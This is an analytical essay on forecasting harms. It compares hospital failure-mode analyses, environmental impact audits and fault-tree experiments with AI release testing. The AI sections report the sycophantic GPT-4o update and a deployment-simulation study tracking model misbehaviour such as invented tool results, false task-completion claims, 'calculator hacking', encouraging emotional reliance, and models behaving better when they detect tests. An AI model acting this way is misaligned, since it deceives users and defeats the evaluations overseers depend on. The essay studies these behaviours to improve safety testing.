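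The ChatGPT case falls between the two. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not turned either concern into a test that new versions had to pass. The testers felt that something was wrong but didn't connect it with those discussions, and the people who decided to release the update heard their unease and set it aside. A researcher would score this as a hit if they counted the internal discussions as the warning, but probably as a miss if they looked only at the testers' reports on this update.

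OpenAI promised changes that address most of these points. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try new versions early, and hold back a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. The last promise is the hardest to keep, because the company would have to delay a version that users appear to like when the only evidence against it is somebody's impression.

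The deepfake laws show that a warning can also fail when people act on it but choose a remedy that covers only part of the problem. Legislators responded to the worry within months, but their laws mostly protected candidates from fake videos and gave voters little protection from a fake voice telling them to stay at home.

### Why three cases can't give a success rate

People study the Cruise crash and the GPT-4o update because they went wrong. This makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose a company releases 100 updates and 5 cause serious trouble. Testers felt uneasy about 4 of those 5, but also about 19 of the 95 that turned out fine.

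| | Serious trouble | No trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers uneasy** | 4 | 19 |
| **Testers content** | 1 | 76 |

Someone who reads only the reports on failures will find that testers gave a warning before 4 of the 5, a coverage of 80%. They would need notes on all 100 updates to see that only 4 of the 23 uneasy verdicts were followed by trouble, a precision of 17%. It might still be sensible to hold back all 23 for another week of testing, if the trouble was bad enough. Companies rarely publish a long explanation of an update that seemed slightly off to testers but then worked well, and in its account of the April release, OpenAI doesn't mention how often its testers had felt the same about earlier ones.

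The election case has the opposite bias, because critics who look back at the warnings of 2024 naturally quote the most dramatic ones. The "atomic bomb" warning is easy to refute. A forecast that campaigns would gradually start using AI in their advertising would have been mostly right, but articles would have been unlikely to mention it because it was dull.

Knowing the outcome also makes a vague warning seem more specific. "Slightly off" now reads like an early report of sycophancy, but before the release it could equally have meant that the model was too chatty, too cold or used too many exclamation marks. Similarly, the words "storm damage" on a slide seem to predict Waymo's trouble with flooded streets only if the reader already knows about the floods. Researchers could test this by showing the original warnings to people who don't know what happened, along with several possible outcomes,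 and asking which outcome each warning describes. If they pick the real outcome no more often than chance, the warning contained no useful information about the kind of harm.

The documents are not equally trustworthy. San Francisco's filings are strong evidence of what the city said, because it sent them to a regulator before the events and they can't have changed since. They are weaker evidence of how often cars blocked the streets, because the city was arguing a case. OpenAI wrote the only detailed account of what its testers said, and it did so after the withdrawal. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. The same caution seems reasonable for OpenAI's account, even though it criticises the company's own decision.

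Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing cases according to the warnings instead of the harms. They might take every objection that a regulator received in a given year, list the specific harms each one named, and follow all the projects for the same length of time, including those that never made the news. They should also score supporters' forecasts. The commission received 39 letters in favour of Cruise's request, many of which predicted safer streets and better transport for disabled people.

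## Hazard forecasts checked in hospitals and environmental planning

Hospital staff and environmental planners have been writing down what could go wrong for decades, and researchers have sometimes checked their lists against what happened. In the hospital studies, researchers mostly start from incidents and check whether anyone had listed them beforehand, while in the environmental audits they start from the predictions and look at the outcomes.

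Hospitals usually forecast hazards with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which aerospace and car engineers also use. In *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025) found it in three quarters of the 62 studies they reviewed.

### How the scoring works

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe five steps. The organisers pick a risky process, such as giving an antibiotic through a drip, and bring together people from the professions involved. The team draws the process as a flowchart and lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, usually from 1 to 10. A high detectability score means staff would probably not notice the failure in time. Finally, the team multiplies each failure's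 three scores and proposes changes, usually starting with the failures with the highest products.

Here is an invented example with two failures.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label on a drip is hard to read | 3 | 9 | 5 | 135 |
| A patient gets a drug they are allergic to | 9 | 5 | 3 | 135 |

The products are equal, although one failure is a nuisance and the other could kill someone. The product is also a poor guide to probability. On the scale that Shebl and colleagues' teams used, a likelihood of 5 means once every six months and a 9 means once every three or four days, about 50 times as often. If staff fail to notice 1% of the allergy errors, one patient is harmed every 50 years at a likelihood of 5, and about one every year at a 9. The product, however, rises only from 135 to 243, or 1.8 times. The scores are ranks, so an 8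 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying them doesn't give a meaningful quantity.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe how a team at a British cancer centre ranked possible failures by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and detectability. The team gave "wrong patient" the maximum severity of 10, but only 2 for likelihood and 2 for detectability, because staff check identities and take images before treatment. Its total of 40 placed it 31st of 36 failures. Positioning a patient less than 5 mm off target scored 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 and ranked fourth, despite its lower severity. Gilmore and Rowbottom recommend sorting by severity first.

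A low product of the scores therefore doesn't mean that the team thought a failure was unlikely, and incident reports can't show that the product was wrong. Researchers can check the team's list of possible failures and, with some care, the separate scores.

### Lists compared with incident reports

In 2009, two teams in the same English hospital trust listed what could go wrong in the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with incidents that staff had reported over the previous three years. Thirteen of the 22 relevant incidents were of a kind the teams had listed. Because the incidents had already happened in the participants' own hospitals, the comparison tested agreement rather than prediction, and it should have been an easy test.

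Gilmore and Rowbottom compared their team's list with 38 incidents from the two years to March 2019 and found that it covered 25 of them. Yang, Cao and colleagues made the same comparison in Seattle for the planning of a high-precision form of radiotherapy, in *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (2015). Their team had listed 63 possible failures, and the list covered 20 of 33 reported near misses.

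Yang and colleagues say that the analysis missed only 17% of failures. They divided the 13 missed near misses by all 76 failures that either the team or the reports identified, including 43 that nobody had reported. The team missed 13 of the 33 near misses that staff reported, or 39%. Yang and colleagues' method also gives a lower figure when the team lists more failures, even ones that never occurred. Adding 100 such failures would have lowered the figure to 7% without any gain in foresight.

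*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (Kornek, Lotter and colleagues, 2024) used incidents that occurred after the list was made. The last row shows the result.

| Study | Incidents came | Incidents covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | Before the list | 13 of 22 | 59% |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | Before the list | 25 of 38 | 66% |
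| Yang and colleagues | Before the list | 20 of 33 | 61% |
| Kornek and colleagues | After the list | 22 of 37 | 59% |

*Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine* cites another institution where the figure was 58%. These results probably agree more closely than we should expect. With only 22 incidents, for example, the plausible range is about 39% to 77%. The lists also differ in how finely they divide the process. Teams using FMEA on one type of radiotherapy listed between 99 and 409 possible failures in the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed.

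### What the teams left out

The teams tended to overlook things that staff did late or not at all, which made up 16 of the 22 missed incidents in the two studies. Seven of the nine incidents that Shebl and colleagues' teams missed were doses the patient never received, which was also the most common kind of failure in the trust's database. Of the 13 that Gilmore and Rowbottom's team missed, six were delays, two were scans that nobody took, and one was a failure to tell a patient that the aim of their treatment had changed. Gilmore and Rowbottom say their discussions had concentrated on wrong actions. They suggest asking what ensures that somebody carries out each step on the flowchart.

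It is less clear whether the missed failures were minor. Yang and colleagues report that the missed failures were significantly less severe than the ones the team had found. But an earlier conference version, *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), reports that three of the 13 had severe or critical ratings in the reporting system. Gilmore and Rowbottom also report low severity scores for the incidents missed in their study, but they point out that the method encourages people to think about measurable physical harm. A delay or a missing explanation can therefore score only 2 even when it greatly distresses a patient.

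The scores from Shebl and colleagues' teams also differed from the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams rated most failures between 5 and 7 for severity, but the reporters recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst, while the reporters had seen what actually happened.

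The teams may still have been right about frequency. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which hospital reporting systems picked up about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. At that rate, a failure that happens every month would produce about 0.7 reports a year. Some teams also score likelihood as if existing quality checks were absent, which influential American guidance recommends, according to Hindmarsh and colleagues. Their scores are forecasts for a hospital without those checks, so they should be higher than the rate in the incident log.

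### A list written before the incidents

Kornek and colleagues' department in Erlangen, Germany, listed 23 possible failures in its standard radiotherapy process before it introduced a new reporting system in September 2022. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the list. How much the list covered depends heavily on what one counts.

| Unit | On the list | Total | Coverage |
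|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports | 91 | 133 | 68% |
| Relevant adverse events and near misses | 22 | 37 | 59% |
| Kinds of failure | 11 | 27 | 41% |

Coverage is highest for reports because 68 of them concerned the same listed failure, in which an organ near the tumour was missing from the treatment plan or wrongly marked. Excluding those 68, the list covers 23 of 65 reports, or 35%. The team had expected this failure several times a year, but staff reported it more than four times a month. The count by kind of failure is approximate because the researchers identified the 16 new kinds from the reports and included some that might only have contributed to an incident.

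Staff never reported the other 12 failures on the list, so precision was 48%. Kornek and colleagues suggest that these failures may be rare, that existing safeguards may prevent them, or that they may have happened without being reported. The team had rated eight of the 12 as happening once a year or less, so 15 months may have been too short to see them. For the other four, the researchers can't tell whether the safeguards worked or reports were missing. AI warnings are hard to check for the same reason when the harm may have been prevented.

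The design probably favours the list a little. Staff reported incidents on a screen that showed the listed failures as buttons, which made it easier to report a failure the team had foreseen. The department was already running the process when it wrote the list, so the team was partly predicting that familiar problems would continue. A comparison with the previous year's incidents would have shown how much the analysis added, but Kornek and colleagues didn't make one.

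### Two teams, two lists

In Shebl and colleagues' study, two teams drew nearly the same flowchart and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. Two competent teams would have written more similar lists if a list of hazards mainly reflected the process.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes how two groups of five examined a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on a "what if" session, in which facilitators asked what would happen if each step went wrong.

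| | FMEA | "What if" session |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 72 | 61 |
| Fully matched by the other group | 16 (22%) | 17 (28%) |
| Partly matched | 14 (19%) | 11 (18%) |
| Not matched | 42 (58%) | 33 (54%) |

(The full matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had listed as one.)

None of the 12 risks the FMEA group considered most serious fully matched a risk on the other list. The two groups differed in method, time and membership, so the study can't show which difference mattered most.

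The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the risks on the other list. If the 72 risks it listed were also 37% of all the risks in the service, the total would be about 195. Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted formula and got 190. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so by that estimate both groups missed about 80.

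This calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks are more likely to turn up on both lists, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also depends on how partial matches are counted, and ranges from about 150 risks if they count fully to about 260 if they don't count at all.

Both lists largely omitted communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, though earlier investigations had identified it as a main source of danger. Both groups had worked from a flowchart that covered only the steps the service itself controlled, so this communication was excluded before anyone began to look for hazards.

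A historical paper in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987) describes the United States government's surveys in the 1850s to choose a route for a transcontinental railway. The surveyors compared gradients, tunnels, fuel and snow, but did not mention the near-extinction of the bison, which the paper counts among the railway's effects.

People in the same team also disagree. When Gilmore and Rowbottom's colleagues scored 34 failures separately, their scores for half of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scales. Some had pictured a severe but rare version of the failure, while others had pictured a mild, common one. Teams can settle these differences by discussion, but the agreed score then describes only the version they chose.

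### Predictions nobody can test

Before a large building project goes ahead, the developer often has to predict its effects on the surroundings in an environmental impact assessment. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000) followed up 865 such predictions from 28 British projects, using site visits, interviews and documents.

| Result | Predictions | Share of all 865 |
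|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly accurate | 383 | 44% |
| Inaccurate | 105 | 12% |
| Impossible to check | 377 | 44% |

Of the 488 predictions that the auditors could check, 383 (78%) were right. Those 383 were 44% of all the predictions, and the figure would rise to 88% if every uncheckable prediction were correct. The main obstacles to checking were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and timing. Better monitoring would solve the first problem and waiting longer might solve the last, but vague wording can't be fixed after the prediction is made.

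Vagueness can also make a prediction look correct. An American audit of 239 forecasts, published in 1987, rated few of them inaccurate. But only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were so vague. Peter Duinker had already put the case against this at a Canadian conference in 1985, in a paper called *Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!*

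The warnings that an AI model "makes mistakes" or may have "broad effects on society" have the same fault. For the housing office's chatbot, "tenants may get confused" cannot be tested. A testable version would be that, in the first six months, at least 1% of tenants who ask about a payment deadline will get the wrong date, as measured by a monthly check of 500 such conversations. This version specifies the harm, the people, the rate, the period and the source of the data, and it could easily be wrong. Scoring only the share of predictions that came true therefore favours vague ones, unless evaluators also report how many were testable.

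EIANZ's *dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, an overview by the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says that report writers tend to hide uncertainty, partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenges. It also says that overestimates and underestimates are both common.

The British auditors found only six impacts that nobody had predicted, a far better result than the hospital teams achieved. EIANZ agrees that assessments rarely miss an impact altogether. Environmental assessments may miss less because "noise" or "traffic" is a much broader category than "wrong route written on the drug chart". The British audit also started from the predictions, so it may have been less likely to find impacts that nobody had listed.

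Studying similar projects can make forecasts more precise. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) gives the example of a proposed marina, for which researchers compared the organisms at existing marinas with those at natural sites nearby. A housing office planning a chatbot for tenants could likewise look at the complaints in cities that already have one.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

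Some of these weaknesses probably aren't specific to medicine. People who plan an AI system could also forget to ask what happens if it does nothing, and two groups would probably list different hazards. An organiser could run two small workshops separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many hazards both had missed.

The coverage of about 60% is harder to transfer to AI systems, because the hospital teams knew the process from daily work and had a flowchart of it. A company could draw a similar chart for an AI system with a single job. One example is Ethos, which uses AI to adapt radiotherapy treatment and is the subject of five of the studies that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed. But nobody can draw a complete flowchart for a general chatbot, because its users keep finding new things to do with it.

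Hospital processes also change, though usually more slowly. Shebl and colleagues warn that the results of an FMEA soon go out of date because guidelines and technology change. One of the 16 failures that Kornek and colleagues added came from an experimental AI model for outlining tumours, which had marked an already treated growth. In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner for the worse within two days, so a 15-month test of a chatbot would have to record which version each incident involved.

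The largest practical difference is in reporting. One radiotherapy department collected 304 reports in 15 months, while the AI Incident Database listed 362 incidents worldwide for 2025. Only six of the department's reports described adverse events, and the rest described near misses and inconveniences, which would rarely reach a journalist. AI developers and the organisations that use their systems could collect such reports from staff, although hospital experience suggests most incidents would still go unreported.

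The hospital studies cover mistakes and technical faults, so they don't show how well people foresee deliberate misuse, which accounts for a large share of AI incidents. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* adapts FMEA to AI and adds a question about how someone could abuse each part of the system. A team that knows its own process well may be no better than anyone else at answering that question.

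## Experiments on foreseeing failures and forecasts scored after release

Hospital teams overlooked late and missing steps in processes they worked with every day, so knowing a process well doesn't prevent omissions. Psychologists had produced a similar oversight in a 1970s experiment with a diagram of reasons a car won't start.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published their experiments with one in *Fault trees* (1978), and their later paper *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes the method. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. Some students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw the tree with three of the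 named branches removed. The instructions warned all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system for 19.5% of failures, the ignition for 14.4%, mischief for 5.1% and other problems for 7.8%. When the first three of these branches were missing, "all other problems" should have received the sum of all four, 46.8%, but it received 14.0%. The table gives the results for two groups of students and for professional mechanics.

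| Who saw the shortened tree, and what was missing | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the shortened tree | What it should have been | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (starting, ignition, mischief) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students (battery, fuel, engine) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics (starting, ignition, mischief) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

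People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group of students, for example, the estimate for the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people. Judging by the last column, experience seems to have helped somewhat more than this description implies. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the difference could be due to chance.

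A second study replicated this result and also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. An incomplete list of hazards may therefore lead people to overlook the hazards it omits and to think the whole system is safer.

The 1978 paper also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. If a workshop form has one box for privacy and three for different kinds of unfair treatment, participants will probably appear more worried about unfair treatment than if each topic had one box.

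These experiments measured whether people's estimates were consistent, not whether they were accurate, because nobody counted real breakdowns. The 46.8% is only what other students estimated when they could see every branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the result. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and, for example, count an ignition fault under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility).

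The best way to improve a workshop depends on which explanation is right. Extra prompts should help if participants can't think of a cause, and clearer definitions should help if the categories are ambiguous. If participants trust the organiser's list too much, it would be better to hide it until they have written their own.

### Memory and the news

When people can't look up how common a danger is, they tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind. Slovic and colleagues report a test of this with 41 causes of death. College students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans each cause killed in a year, and researchers compared the estimates with official statistics and with coverage in two newspapers. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran roughly three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease.

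The estimates had a correlation of about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. Holding the true death rate constant raised the correlation to 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other. So among equally deadly causes, people tended to give higher estimates for those that got more coverage. Slovic and colleagues add that editors could instead be covering what readers already consider important.

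Incident databases built from press reports could share errors with people's worries about AI in the same way. The error could be detected in the study of causes of death only because death statistics provided a third measure. For AI fraud or harmful chatbot replies, the nearest equivalent would be a survey of victims or a company's own logs.

Experts also miss hazards when they consider the parts of a system separately. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. The DC-10's designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people then felt safe enough to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss rose.

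### Tools that help people think of harms

Developers might foresee more failures if they knew more about earlier ones. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, cite a 2019 survey of people who work with machine learning, in which more than half said they had discovered serious issues only after deployment. They also point out that similar failures recur. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and six years later Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates.

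Feffer and colleagues had university students explore the AI Incident Database in an 80-minute class and fill in questionnaires before and after. Afterward, the students said they better understood how common and severe AI harms were. The class didn't test whether they could foresee a failure they hadn't read about.

Other researchers built AHA!, a 2023 framework with the same purpose. It uses a language model to write short stories about how a system's errors could hurt different people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) groups AHA! with other tools that generate realistic examples to help developers consider a wider range of consequences. The table compares AHA! with three tools mentioned earlier.

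| Tool | What the researchers compared | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! (2023) | Nothing, as far as later descriptions show | Opinions of responsible-AI researchers in interviews |
| Farsight (2024) | Two versions of the tool and a written guide | Number of harms named, and ratings of likelihood and severity |
| ECHO (2025) | Scenarios with different biases, settings and people affected | Which harms students and a language model thought might follow |
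| RiskLens (2026) | The tool's choice of past incidents and a simple text search | Which choice a language model found more relevant |

*Farsight* is the strongest of these experiments because its designers assigned people to tools at random, as far as their schedules allowed. The 42 participants, recruited at Google, first had ten minutes to list harms from an email summariser without help. They then used Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide on a classifier for toxic text, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used Farsight named 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used the simpler version named 3.0 more. The number hardly changed for those who had used the written guide (−0.1).

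The finding that the quality of the harms stayed about the same is much weaker. Seven people, including four of the study's authors, rated 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings this noisy could hide a real improvement or decline. Even people who work on responsible AI agreed little on which harms were likely, so their ratings are a poor substitute for observing what happens.

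Before using Farsight, most participants looked for harms by starting from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterward, more of them started from who would use the product, and considered people who would never use it. This change seems useful because most recorded harm from generative AI fell on people who weren't using the system. Several participants said imagining the uses was the hardest part, and one said that "often you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it".

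Tantalaki and colleagues designed ECHO to link harms to decisions made during development. Their scenarios varied the type of bias. In some, for example, the training data left out part of the population, and in others a hospital let a tool built to assist doctors make decisions alone. The results show which harms people associate with each bias. But if students and a language model both expect biased hiring software to deprive applicants of opportunities, they may have learned this from the same public discussion.

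The evidence for RiskLens is partly circular. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the training examples and to judge the results. In a check of 50 comparisons, an author agreed with GPT-4o 86% of the time, which is reassuring, but an author isn't an independent checker either. A later version added features that users had asked for and won 91.4% of comparisons. That score isn't comparable with the earlier 86.2%, because the judge followed new criteria drawn from the same users' comments.

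Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to write a risk assessment plan and then revise it after using RiskLens. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 criteria, including completeness and rigour. Nobody else rated the plans, and no comparison group revised its plans without the tool, so the higher ratings could reflect people's usual belief that their second draft is better.

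So none of the four tools has been tested on whether it helps people name harms that later occur. Such a test would need to be fairly large. Suppose that each product causes two kinds of harm in its first year, that unaided teams foresee half of these, and that a tool raises that share to 65%. A trial with 50 teams using the tool and 50 without it would have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 170 teams in total.

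### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In July 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that made numerical forecasts and checked them after release. Their method has five steps.

1. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
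2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model with fixed instructions counts the replies that fall into each known category. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same count on real conversations with the new model.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hateful replies or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine cover deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who had let OpenAI use their data. It left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

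For example, GPT-5.2 produced 17.8 replies with hateful content per 100,000. The simulation predicted a rate of 25.1 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate after release was 39.0. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of about 1.6.

### Getting the direction right

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, an older OpenAI test using messages that had already led a model to misbehave. The older test covers only nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%).

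The gap is partly due to extremist content, which is very rare. The older test found no extremist replies from any of the models, so it wrongly forecast no change three times. Excluding extremist content, the simulation would have been right in 9 of 10 cases and the older test in 7 of 10.

Someone deciding whether to release a model also can't know which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the older test in 16 (59%), a much smaller improvement than in the headline figures.

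Only 4 of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, the model for which the researchers committed to their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and the older test got two right. The other nine comparisons were retrospective.

### Getting the rate right

The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates across 20 categories in three releases. Williams and colleagues calculated it on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting half the actual rate counts as the same size of error whether that rate is 20 or 200.

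This figure is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 made up facts about 320 times in 100,000 replies and produced extremist content about 5 times. Anyone who knew the previous model's rates could have roughly predicted that order. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecaster who repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

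The researchers' preregistered main test compared the simulation's forecasts with this no-change forecast. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of misbehaving replies. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but on average it did no better than assuming no change (p = 0.66). The table shows two of its better forecasts and three of its worst, as rates per 100,000 replies.

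| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The overall result also depends heavily on one category, made-up facts, because the scoring method gives common misbehaviours the most weight. Without that category, the simulation would beat the no-change forecast on average, but there is no good reason to leave it out.

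Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and these didn't clearly beat either the no-change forecast or the older test. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors, including an earlier rate of made-up facts entered as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The improved forecasts are a fair test of the method, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

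### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast of no change would have been off by a factor of about 3.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than to changes in what users asked. They suspect that the software they used to generate the replies contributed to these differences, and they have since changed it. They estimate that if the simulation had copied the real environment perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

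A perfect copy is hard to build when a model can act. A coding assistant may read files, run programs and send requests over the internet, and letting an unreleased model do this for real could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. In a further experiment, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulating model could consult the original files and earlier responses, a judge trying to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Without access to those files and responses, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

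Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that the audit can find something new. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and auditing a simulated deployment would have found it before release. But the researchers tested this only in retrospect, and on one fairly common behaviour. In the roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they could expect to notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least about three times per 100,000 replies.

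Much rarer failures can still be serious. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, which matters because models may behave better when they detect a test. A language model asked to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

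Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### A bad reply is not yet a harm

The study predicts what a model will write. To get from there to harm, one needs two more quantities:

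Harms = replies × share that misbehave × chance that a misbehaving reply hurts someone

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies and encourages emotional reliance in 32 of every 100,000, or 320,000 in total. If one in 1,000 of those replies harms the user, 320 people are harmed, and if one in 100 does, 3,200 are. The simulation forecasts only how many replies encourage reliance. The study didn't follow users, so it doesn't estimate how many of them are harmed.

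The chance of harm also differs between categories. Calculator hacking is dishonest, but the user may still get the right answer. A reply that confirms a delusion could contribute to a catastrophe for one user and have no effect on another. The simulation generates only one reply at a time, so it can't show how months of conversation affect someone.

Many harms occur without the model giving a bad reply. When machine-written submissions overwhelm a magazine's editors, for example, researchers who measured only the model's behavior would find nothing wrong.

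The same language model makes the counts before and after release. If it fails to detect a subtle kind of manipulation both times, the forecast will look accurate. The categories come from OpenAI and include replies that reinforce delusions, but not flattery as such, which was the main fault of the GPT-4o update. The audit for new behaviours is supposed to fill such gaps, much as "all other problems" did in the fault tree.

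Even so, the forecast for emotional reliance matters because this category is closer than most to a harm people have reported. The simulation suggested the rate would stay about the same or fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous level. A company relying on the forecast would have had no reason to prepare for the increase.

### Probabilities of harm to people

Forecasts of harm itself mostly concern large events years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and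 35% among the public.

On this question, the public was less worried than the specialists, although surveys of public fears often suggest widespread alarm. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, unlike in the research on extreme outcomes that Saeri and colleagues cite. The results may differ because fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than a global catastrophe.

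Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. Combining the two answers gives a probability of about 16% by 2031 for the experts (0.62 × 0.25) and about 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because they multiply medians from two different questions.

The institute reports no outcomes or accuracy scores for these questions yet. They could resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until the end of 2050.

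Figures for cybercrime will be available sooner, starting with the FBI's total for reported losses in 2026. The total for 2025 was nearly $21 billion. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. But people may still disagree in 2027 about whether progress is slow or rapid, and the FBI's total includes crimes that involve no AI.

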